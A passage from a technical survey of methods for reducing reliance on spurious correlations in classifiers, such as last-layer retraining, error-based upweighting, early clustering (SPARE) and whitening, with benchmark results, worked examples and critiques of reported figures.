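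Maps of where individual neurons, the coordinates of the representation, respond in an image give more direct evidence. Some neurons responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, and DFR had given these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. But DFR also kept some neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A last layer has one weight per neuron for each class score, so it can't keep such a neuron's response to lesions and drop its response to patches.

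A linear classifier can sometimes recover the core feature by combining mixed neurons. Suppose one neuron computes $c + s$ and another $c + 2s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ the spurious one. Twice the first minus the second is exactly $c$. However, if each neuron also carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the combination has noise of variance $5\sigma^2$. Its weights also have an $\ell_1$ norm of 3, compared with 1 for the first neuron alone, so the $\ell_1$ penalty discourages it. The cancellation only works for neurons that add the two features, and would not work for one that switches from the lesion to the patch.

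Le and colleagues based their account on a few example images. They caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not hold for other datasets.

### Replacing average pooling with attention

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of this mixing to global average pooling. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of grids called feature maps. Each cell of a grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at one location. Global average pooling averages each grid into a single number, and these numbers form the representation. If the same feature map responds to a bird in one place and to water in another, the average merges the two responses.

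To measure the mixing, they replace the core part of an image with the core part of another image and record how much an output changes, $E_{\text{core}}$. They do the same for the spurious part to get $E_{\text{spu}}$. The "core effect percentage" is the average over images of

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}} \times 100\%.$$

A value near 100% means the output depends almost entirely on the core feature, and a value near 50% means it depends equally on both.

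They computed this for images that join a digit, the spurious feature, to a photograph from one of ten classes. After ERM, many whole feature maps scored around 50%, but individual cells often scored close to 0% or 100%. The two features were in separate locations until the pooling merged them. The network's predictions scored 69.9% after ERM and 81.6% after DFR. A network trained on data without the correlation scored 95.6%.

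Deep Attention Reweighting, or DAR, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$h_j = \sum_{p} a_j(p)\, A_j(p),$$

where $A_j(p)$ is the activation of feature map $j$ at location $p$, and $a_j(p)$ is a weight that depends on the image. An attention module computes the weights by comparing the activations at each location with learned query vectors. The queries take no account of position, so the module selects locations by their content, wherever the bird happens to be. The encoder stays frozen, and only the attention module and the last layer train on the balanced data, which here consists of 1,000 images. DAR raised the core effect percentage of the predictions to 95.2%.

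Chew and Wang compared the methods on six datasets, including Spawrious, which has generated pictures of dog breeds against different backgrounds, and Spuco-Animals, which has four classes of animals and is set up like Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on the minority groups combined.

| Dataset | DFR | DAR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and photographs | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Spawrious | 94.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
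| Waterbirds | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| Spuco-Animals | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| CelebA | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |

These networks were smaller and started from random weights, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier DFR results. DAR beat DFR on every dataset, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Extra trainable parameters do not seem to explain the improvement, since retraining the last convolutional layer along with the last layer involved more parameters and helped less.

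DAR depends on the two features being in different places, and it applies only to networks that pool over locations. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, it did no better than DFR. The measurements of mixing come from images with the digit and the photograph in separate halves, which is close to the ideal case for DAR.

### Using features from earlier layers

The last layer can only reweight the features that reach it, and later layers sometimes suppress core features that earlier layers contain. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to features from all layers.

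The method first joins the features from every layer into one vector and fits a linear classifier to it on group-balanced data. This step uses a group lasso penalty, which tends to set all of a feature's weights, one for each class, to zero together. The method then ranks the features by the size of their weights, keeps a top fraction, and fits a final classifier to those on balanced validation data.

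Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, another collection of skin lesions, compared with the researchers' own runs of DFR, but it fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The case for using earlier layers is modest, because the HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs and the CelebA result is barely above the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. Most of the selected features also came from the deeper layers. When the researchers selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

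### When the core feature is noisy

Hill and colleagues consider it an open question why ERM learns the core feature at all when a spurious one is available. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) offers a partial answer, which implies that last-layer retraining will sometimes fail.

In their model, the label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, and at test time it is pure noise. A linear predictor that minimises the training loss uses both features, because combining two noisy signals gives a better estimate than either does alone. The share of weight on the core feature is

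$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

Suppose the spurious noise has variance 9 and the core noise has variance 1. The core feature then gets 0.9 of the weight. If the network has compressed both features into a single number, a new last layer can only rescale that number. Scaling it up by a ninth restores the core feature to full weight. If the variances are swapped, the core feature gets 0.1 of the weight and the spurious one 0.9. Restoring the core feature then means multiplying by 10, which also raises the weight on the spurious feature, now pure noise, from 0.9 to 9. A smaller multiplier adds less noise but leaves the core feature underweighted, so no rescaling works well.

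Ye and colleagues prove versions of this for a two-layer linear network with several learned features and unlimited data. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the test error after retraining approaches at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2 / \eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible error. In the first example, that is at most about 11% above the best possible error. When the core noise is much larger than the spurious noise, the error can be far above the best possible.

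Waterbirds is favourable for retraining the last layer because the bird always determines the label, while the background is misleading in 5% of training images. Colored MNIST looks less suitable because its flipped labels make digit shape less reliable than colour during training. Ye and colleagues used images that join two pictures, added noise to each feature, and started from ImageNet weights. When the core feature was the noisier of the two, training the network by ERM before fitting the last layer gave worse results than fitting that layer to the unchanged ImageNet features.

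The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, first learns prominent features without labels, for example by principal component analysis, and freezes them so that training on the labels can't change them. It then trains the remaining features on the labels in the ordinary way, and finally refits the last layer on data from the test environment. On three datasets with spurious correlations, it beat the other methods by averages of 1.4, 0.3 and 4.1 points, with larger gains when the features were very noisy.

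## Finding the examples to upweight without group labels

DFR and Group DRO both fit weights on data labelled with the spurious feature. The methods in this section instead estimate the groups from the behaviour of an ordinary network. A network that relies on the background tends to misclassify waterbirds on land, gives their correct class a low probability and takes longer to fit them. One can use any of these signs to pick out likely minority examples and upweight them in a second round of training.

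### Upweighting the errors of an undertrained model

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses misclassification as the sign.

1. Train an identification model by ERM for only $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a second model by ERM, repeating every example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

The second model therefore minimises

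$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for examples in $E$ and 1 for all the others.

Training of the identification model has to stop early because a fully trained network fits nearly all its training examples, which would leave $E$ almost empty. If training stops too early, $E$ fills up with examples the network hasn't learned yet. On Waterbirds, values of $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs worked well, and accuracy was lower outside that range.

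JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Averaged over four benchmarks, it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO.

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to see what was in the error set. On Waterbirds, it held 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The reported figures imply that the set had about 257 images, including roughly 136 waterbirds on water and 69 landbirds on water (little more than a third of that group). Waterbirds on water are a majority group, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the model got so many wrong because waterbirds as a class make up only 23% of the training data.

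JTT works partly by balancing the classes. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. The particular images in the error set hardly mattered, since swapping each one for a random image from the same group gave 86.0%.

Keeping the set fixed mattered. When the researchers recomputed it from the second model's errors every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, and when they did so every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%. This may explain why an older method, CVaR DRO, does worse. It minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss, so its set changes constantly. On Waterbirds, that set sometimes contained as little as 20% of the worst group, and the final worst-group accuracy was 75.9%.

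### Weighting held-out examples by confidence

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), from Qiu and colleagues, does not require stopping training early because it uses examples the network has not trained on. A network can fit every minority example in its training set and still do badly on new ones.

AFR splits the training set at random. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the examples until convergence, then freezes the encoder and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each held-out example gets the weight

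$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favour badly predicted examples, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$.

Suppose $\gamma = 4.4$ and the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land. Both images are of waterbirds, so the class factors cancel, and the second image gets $e^{4.4 \times 0.85} \approx 42$ times the weight of the first. Unlike JTT, AFR has no cut-off between correct and incorrect predictions. A waterbird that the network classified correctly with a probability of only 0.60 would get nearly five times the weight of the first image. At this value of $\gamma$, the four Waterbirds groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, fairly close to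 equal shares.

The example weights stay fixed while the last layer trains. The held-out 20% should contain only about 11 waterbirds on land, so the last layer could overfit. AFR therefore adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$, which keeps the new last-layer weights $\phi$ near the original ones $\hat\phi$.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) is a related method that trains a second network to give similar representations to examples of the same class that the first network classified differently. The chest X-rays come from two collections, and the spurious feature is which collection an image came from.

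| Dataset | ERM | JTT | CnC | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | – | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 52.3% | – | 56.0% |

AFR's main advantage over JTT is training speed. It added 6% to ERM's training time on average, while JTT added 205% and CnC 550%. JTT takes so long because its first model converges slowly under heavy regularisation and its second trains on a much larger dataset.

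On CelebA, AFR falls well short of CnC. The ERM network is least accurate on blond men and next least accurate on blond women, who outnumber blond men by more than ten to one. Any weighting that favours badly predicted examples therefore gives most of the extra weight to the women. Qiu and colleagues found no value of $\gamma$ that balanced the groups. They also trained a small neural network to choose the weights from the first model's predictions and the class label, but it couldn't balance them either. With weights based on the true groups, the same procedure reached 86%. The predictions apparently lack the information needed to balance the groups, so JTT should have the same limit.

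### Inferring environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes EIIL, a method that tries to infer which environment (data source or set of conditions) each example came from. Methods that look for invariant features, which predict the label in the same way in every environment, normally need this information.

EIIL takes a reference model trained by ERM and gives each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. It then adjusts these probabilities to make the reference model as inconsistent as possible between the two. It measures inconsistency with a penalty on how much rescaling the model's outputs would change each environment's loss. Suppose the reference model uses only the background. Larger outputs would lower the loss on images whose background matches the bird and raise it on the rest, so separating the two groups gives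 a large penalty. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) analyses this case, in which the environment records whether the spurious feature agrees with the label. After inferring the environments, EIIL trains a second model on them, for example with Group DRO.

If the reference model had used the bird instead, the same procedure would have found a split that gives no information about backgrounds. *ZIN* (2022) proves that learning invariant features from pooled data without environment labels is impossible in general. For example, a set of coloured digits might have labels that usually match both colour and shape. Colour is the spurious feature if the task is to read digits, but shape is the spurious feature if the task is to sort by colour. The training data could be identical for both tasks.

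All of these methods therefore need the extra assumption that an ordinary network learns the spurious feature first or relies on it most.

### Why the groups separate early in training

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) work out when that assumption holds for a two-layer network. They model each input as the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and random noise. All the feature vectors are perpendicular to one another. In Waterbirds, each type of bird and each type of background would have its own vector.

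Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and its outputs are close to zero. Each gradient step then adds to the model's weights roughly the average over the training set of label times input, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Every waterbird on water adds a little of the water vector, and every landbird on water subtracts the same amount, so what accumulates is proportional to the difference between the two counts. The contribution of water to the output is the inner product of the water vector with these weights, which brings in the vector's squared length. After $t$ steps, the core and spurious features of class $c$ push the output towards that class by about

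$$\kappa t\, \lVert v_c \rVert^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa t\, \lVert v_s \rVert^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_c$ is the number in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number in class $c$ that have the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class that have it. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the learning rate, the activation function and the input dimension.

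The Waterbirds counts show what this implies. Suppose that all the vectors have length one, and set $\kappa t$ to one. Water pushes towards "waterbird" by $(1{,}057 - 184)/4{,}795 = 0.18$, and land pushes towards "landbird" by $(3{,}498 - 56)/4{,}795 = 0.72$. The birds themselves contribute 0.23 for waterbirds and 0.77 for landbirds. Leaving out the noise, the outputs are:

| Group | Bird | Background | Output |
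|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| Waterbird on land | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Landbird on water | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.59 |
| Landbird on land | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 |

Within each class, a gap of 0.90 separates the majority from the minority. The two minority groups have almost the same output, so we have to look for the gap in each class separately. Doubling the length of the background vectors would quadruple the gap without changing the birds' contributions. The groups are hard to separate if the spurious feature is small, the minority group is nearly as large as the majority, or the noise is larger than the gap.

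A second theorem covers the point at which the linear model has converged. It depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, $R = \sigma / \lVert v \rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise along that feature. To get an output of 1 from a feature, the model has to multiply it by $1/\lVert v \rVert$, which scales its noise to $R$. Fitting the labels therefore favours the feature with the lower ratio. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are very small, the core feature's contribution to the output for majority examples is at most about

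$$\sqrt{2}\, \frac{R_s}{R_c},$$

where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios of the spurious and core features. With $R_s = 0.05$ and $R_c = 0.5$, the core feature contributes at most 0.14 to an output that should be 1 or −1. With equal ratios, the bound is 1.41 and rules nothing out. The spurious feature crowds out the core feature when $R_s$ is much smaller than both $R_c$ and 1.

By then the network has almost no loss left on the majority examples, so they contribute little to learning the core feature. Later in training it fits the small minority groups by memorising them. This may explain why the networks Shah and colleagues studied relied entirely on simple features, although the proof covers only the early training of a simple network on idealised data.

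### Clustering the outputs after one or two epochs

The method that Yang and colleagues built on this theory is called SPARE, for "separate early and resample".

1. Train the network by ERM for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs, for example with k-means. Choose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next one.
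3. Train the network on batches in which the probability of drawing an example is proportional to $(1/\text{cluster size})^{\lambda}$.

With $\lambda = 1$, every cluster in a class is drawn equally often. Yang and colleagues raise $\lambda$ to 2 or 3 when the silhouette score is below 0.9, which favours the small clusters. With $\lambda = 2$, for example, a cluster of 100 examples is drawn nine times as often as a cluster of 900.

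The table gives their worst-group accuracies. Only Group DRO had group labels for the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 81.7% | 50.6% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE is also fast. On Waterbirds it took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for ERM and just over 9 hours for JTT.

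Better groups explain only part of SPARE's lead. Applying JTT's upsampling to the groups SPARE found on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2%, about three points above JTT with its own error set. Switching to SPARE's sampling added another 5.4 points. On CelebA, SPARE's groups were more closely associated with gender, while those from JTT and EIIL mostly followed hair colour, which is the label.

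Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has no planted spurious feature. The clusters showed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. They then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand. SPARE raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3% and on the insect minority from 91.7% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. JTT did as well on the frogs but cut accuracy on the insect minority to 75.0%.

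The frog result may be based on very few images. The accuracies for the frog minority match 21, 24 and 18 correct answers out of 26, the last of which is EIIL's 69.2%.

This experiment also exposed a weakness of methods based on errors. In all nine classes, EIIL's second inferred environment consisted of images that the reference model misclassified. In natural data, such a set will include mislabelled and unusual images as well as minority examples, and upweighting them can do harm. EIIL lowered accuracy on both minority groups.

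### Group labels for validation

None of these methods uses group labels to fit a network's weights, but most use them to choose settings. JTT needs values for $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, and Liu and colleagues picked the values with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried picking the settings with the best average accuracy instead. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracies on the test set. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and upweights the examples that the biased model fails on.

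| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT did worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% that ERM reached with them. Much of the benefit attributed to these methods therefore depends on the labelled validation set. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training, which lead networks to memorise minority examples.

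The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. AFR came close to its best Waterbirds result with only five labelled images, probably because the choice of $\gamma$ hardly matters there. Every value from 0 to 30 gave a large improvement over ERM. Even $\gamma = 0$ helped, since the class factor alone upweights waterbirds.

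SPARE depends less on validation labels than JTT does, but Yang and colleagues still used them on the benchmarks, where they chose the epoch for clustering by how well the clusters recovered the labelled validation groups. Their theory narrows the choice to the first few epochs, so a wrong guess should do less harm than it does with JTT. On Restricted ImageNet they had no such labels, so they tried epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and compared the final models' average accuracy. They made that comparison on the test set, which one would normally not use for such choices.

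*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier in place of labels for the spurious feature. With $K$ classes, the pairs of true label and biased prediction divide the validation examples into $K^2$ cells, and the validation score is the average of the cells' accuracies. In Waterbirds, the four cells are the four groups if the biased classifier predicts "waterbird" exactly when the background is water. If it has learned some other feature, the score measures robustness to the wrong one.

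Collecting group labels also requires knowing what the spurious feature is. Some recent methods try to make the inferred groups easier to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes groups of texts with logical expressions that a person can read and reuse as group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into a tree-shaped network. The network sends each example to an "easy" or a "hard" node according to whether the prediction was correct, and these routes become the group labels for the next round of training. At test time, the route indicates which group a new example probably belongs to.

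### When there are two spurious features

Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy on UrbanCars drops, compared with data like the training data, when the background, the second object or both don't match the type of car. They inferred the groups for JTT and EIIL after one or two epochs.

| Method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, epoch 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
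| JTT, epoch 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

Waiting one more epoch made JTT and EIIL less dependent on the object and more dependent on the background. Correcting for one feature can leave a model relying on the other. For example, suppose each feature matches the class in 95% of images, independently of the other. Upweighting the images with a mismatched background to half of the total weight stops the background from predicting the class. But 95% of the upweighted images still have a matching object, so the object becomes the best shortcut available. Yang and colleagues think JTT and EIIL have this problem because they find too few of the minority examples and have to upweight those few heavily.

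The table shows a trade-off between the two features. It does not give ERM's drop for each feature separately, so it does not show that either method increased reliance on one of them above its original level. Both methods had much better worst-group accuracy than ERM.

The SPARE results for UrbanCars are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues calculate worst-group accuracy by subtracting the largest drop from the accuracy on data like the training data. For JTT, this gives the reported 55.8% (95.9% − 40.1). For SPARE, it gives 87.7% (96.6% − 8.9), but they report 76.9%. Both SPARE figures are far above JTT's.

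### Using signs of memorisation

JTT and SPARE have to pick out the minority examples before the network fits them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) examines the network afterwards. If a network has memorised an example instead of applying a general rule, a small change to the input should be more likely to change its prediction.

Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds until convergence, blurred every training image and recorded which predictions changed. They changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 images whose predictions changed, 169 were from minority groups. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction had changed and trained a new network, sampling all four sets equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true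 groups. The method doesn't require group labels or choosing an epoch. But the evidence comes from a single run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use an example's average loss over all training epochs as a proxy for memorisation. They first prove that a single score of this kind is misleading, under a condition similar to the one in SPARE's first theorem. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples belongs to majority groups, and the strength of the spurious feature times $(2\alpha - 1)$ exceeds the strength of the core feature, then early in training every minority example has a higher expected loss than every majority example. For example, an ordinary bird on the wrong background would be scored as harder than a very unusual bird on the right one.

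To fix this, they train two models and compute a score from each. The first repeatedly upweights the examples it already fits best, which makes it rely mainly on the spurious feature. The second trains with the logarithm of the first model's probabilities added to its own class scores. It has little left to learn from examples that the first model classifies confidently and correctly, so it mainly learns what the first one missed. The researchers then select 10% of the training set, starting with examples that were hard for the first model and filling any remaining places with majority examples that cover the whole range of difficulty for the second.

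Ordinary training on this tenth of Waterbirds, with the classes balanced, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the same training on the full dataset and 62.2% on a random tenth. On the paper's version of UrbanCars, the selected tenth gave 84.3% and the full dataset 66.0%. The size of the subset may have helped on Waterbirds. The full training set contains 240 minority images, and a tenth of it is about 480 images, so a subset of this size that included every minority image would be half minority examples.

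Upweighting can encourage memorisation, because the network trains on the same few images repeatedly. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new training images instead of repeating old ones, and reports worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without group labels.

### Combining several representations

Qiu and colleagues' experiment on CelebA suggested that the first model's predictions do not contain enough information to balance the groups. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the missing information in other networks. Their method, CHORD, uses frozen encoders pretrained for different purposes, such as matching images to captions, because a spurious feature that is hard to isolate in one representation may be easier to isolate in another.

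1. In each representation, compute the mean of every class. Mark an example as an outlier if it lies closer to the mean of another class than to its own.
2. Return to the representation of the network to be corrected. For each split into outliers and other examples, learn to rescale the coordinates so that both parts of a class move towards the midpoint between them.
3. Keep an outlier as a likely minority example only if it was also an outlier in this representation and the rescaling moves it back to its own class.
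4. Combine the results from all the representations into sampling weights, and fit a new last layer on batches drawn half from the likely minority examples and half from the majority.

The second and third steps filter out splits based on features the network doesn't use. For example, another encoder might split the photographs by head position. If the network doesn't use head position, removing that difference should not bring misplaced examples back to their class, so the split would have little effect.

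CHORD reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 75.3% on MultiNLI. These figures slightly exceed those of DFR, which uses group labels. However, Li and colleagues used the validation set for every step after the initial training. On Waterbirds, that set is better balanced than the training set, and given Hill and colleagues' findings, this could account for much of the gain. The CelebA result is stronger evidence for CHORD, because blond men are about as rare in its validation set as in its training set.

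The extra encoders seem to help on CelebA. With only the network's own representation, worst-group accuracy was 84.3%, and adding any one of the six encoders raised it to between 86.3% and 87.8%. When the researchers replaced the splits from all six with random splits of the same sizes, worst-group accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the filter apparently can't make up for many uninformative splits.

Li and colleagues also tested CHORD on recordings of actors expressing six emotions. They defined the groups only after training, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know in advance which feature will cause trouble. They evaluated the same model with groups based on sex, race, two divisions by age, and sex and race together. Under all five definitions, its worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's, by 4.7 to 11.9 points. Like DFR, CHORD depends on the encoder having learned the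 core feature.

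## Equalising the scale of features by whitening

The methods so far use group labels or a network's mistakes to find where the spurious feature misleads. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use neither in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They rescale the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, then fit a new last layer to it. This works if spurious features tend to lie in directions where the representation varies a lot, because linear classifiers rely more on such directions.

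### The transformation

The covariance matrix of a set of representations has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $u_k$, and the components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. Whitening subtracts the mean $\bar h$ and divides each component by its standard deviation:

$$z_k = \frac{u_k \cdot (h - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}.$$

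The data then have a variance of one in every direction in which they varied at all.

Standardising, which DFR does before fitting its last layer, rescales each coordinate separately and leaves the correlations between them unchanged. If 100 standardised coordinates all carry the same background signal, the variance along their shared direction is 100, which whitening would reduce to one.

### Why a probe prefers high-variance directions

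Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training data. The max-margin classifier is the one that solves

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot h_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and centred representations. Logistic regression approaches the direction of this solution as its $\ell_2$ penalty, the penalty on squared weights, shrinks to zero. So does gradient descent without a penalty if it runs for long enough.

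To see which directions the classifier prefers, Holstege and colleagues rewrite the problem in whitened coordinates. If $v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(u_k \cdot w)$, then $v \cdot z_i = w \cdot h_i$, so every prediction stays the same. But the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A classifier can therefore use a direction with a large eigenvalue while adding little to the squared norm of its weights. In the drawing with birds on one axis and backgrounds on the other, suppose the background values are $\pm 5$ instead of $\pm 1$. A weight of 0.2 on the background then moves the output by 1 and adds 0.04 to the squared norm. The bird needs a weight of 1 to move the output as far, which adds 25 times as much, even though the bird predicts the label better. Relying on the background misclassifies the minority examples, but in a high-dimensional representation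 the classifier can fit those using noise.

The max-margin argument may not apply to last layers as people usually train them, since Hill and colleagues found these still far from the max-margin classifier. However, an $\ell_2$ penalty of ordinary size has the same effect. In whitened coordinates, the penalised loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, v \cdot z_i}\right) + \tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

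where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting the classifier to whitened data replaces the last term with $\tau \sum_k v_k^2$, which treats all directions alike.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* supports this account for linear regression. If the label is a linear function of the core feature plus noise, and there are more examples than dimensions, an unpenalised regression doesn't rely on the spurious feature in expectation, but one with an $\ell_2$ penalty does. The paper also proves that a very wide network with random, fixed hidden weights behaves like a penalised regression even when it is trained without a penalty, so leaving out the penalty doesn't necessarily remove the preference.

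Whitening also changes the margins that the classifier is trained towards. The margin of an example is $m_i = y_i\, w \cdot h_i$. On whitened data, the max-margin problem amounts to minimising the average of $m_i^2$ while keeping every $m_i$ at 1 or more, so the ideal solution gives all examples a margin of exactly 1. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) had already argued for such uniform margins, proved that they guarantee that a classifier relies only on the core feature in a simple linear task, and proposed loss functions that encourage them. Spectral decoupling, from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), is a related method that penalises the squared outputs of a network instead of its squared weights. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model, its basic form is the same as $\ell_2$-penalised logistic regression on whitened data.

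### A case with exact weights

Holstege and colleagues work out the weights for artificial data with a core coordinate, a spurious coordinate and many noise coordinates. The core coordinate equals the label plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious coordinate is $\gamma$ times an attribute of $\pm 1$ that has correlation $\rho$ with the label, again with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added before the scaling. As the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow, with more noise coordinates than examples, the max-margin weights after whitening approach

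$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\left((1+\sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2\right)}.$$

These are the weights for the original, unwhitened coordinates. If $\sigma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 5$, the attribute matches the label in 90% of examples and the spurious coordinate has five times the scale of the core one. The core weight is then $0.37 / 0.3801 \approx 0.97$, and the spurious weight is $0.008 / (5 \times 0.3801) \approx 0.004$. Since the spurious coordinate is usually close to $\pm 5$, it moves the output by only about 0.02. Making $\gamma$ ten times larger would make the spurious weight ten times smaller, so this contribution would not change.

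Whitening doesn't remove the statistical reason to use a spurious feature when the core feature is noisy, as in the model of Ye and colleagues. With $\sigma = 1$, the same formula gives a contribution to the output of about 0.40 from the core feature and about 0.24 from the spurious one, even though their scales are equal.

The weights can also be far from their limits. In one simulation, Holstege and colleagues used the first set of values with 1,000 examples and about 2,000 noise coordinates with a combined length of around 20. For these settings, the expression they derive the limits from gives weights of roughly 0.64 and 0.057. The spurious feature then contributes 0.28, a little under half as much as the core feature.

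On test data in which the attribute matched the label only half the time, whitening gave the simulated classifiers almost perfect accuracy in every group when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there were more, accuracy was lower but still far better than without whitening.

### Too few examples to measure the variances

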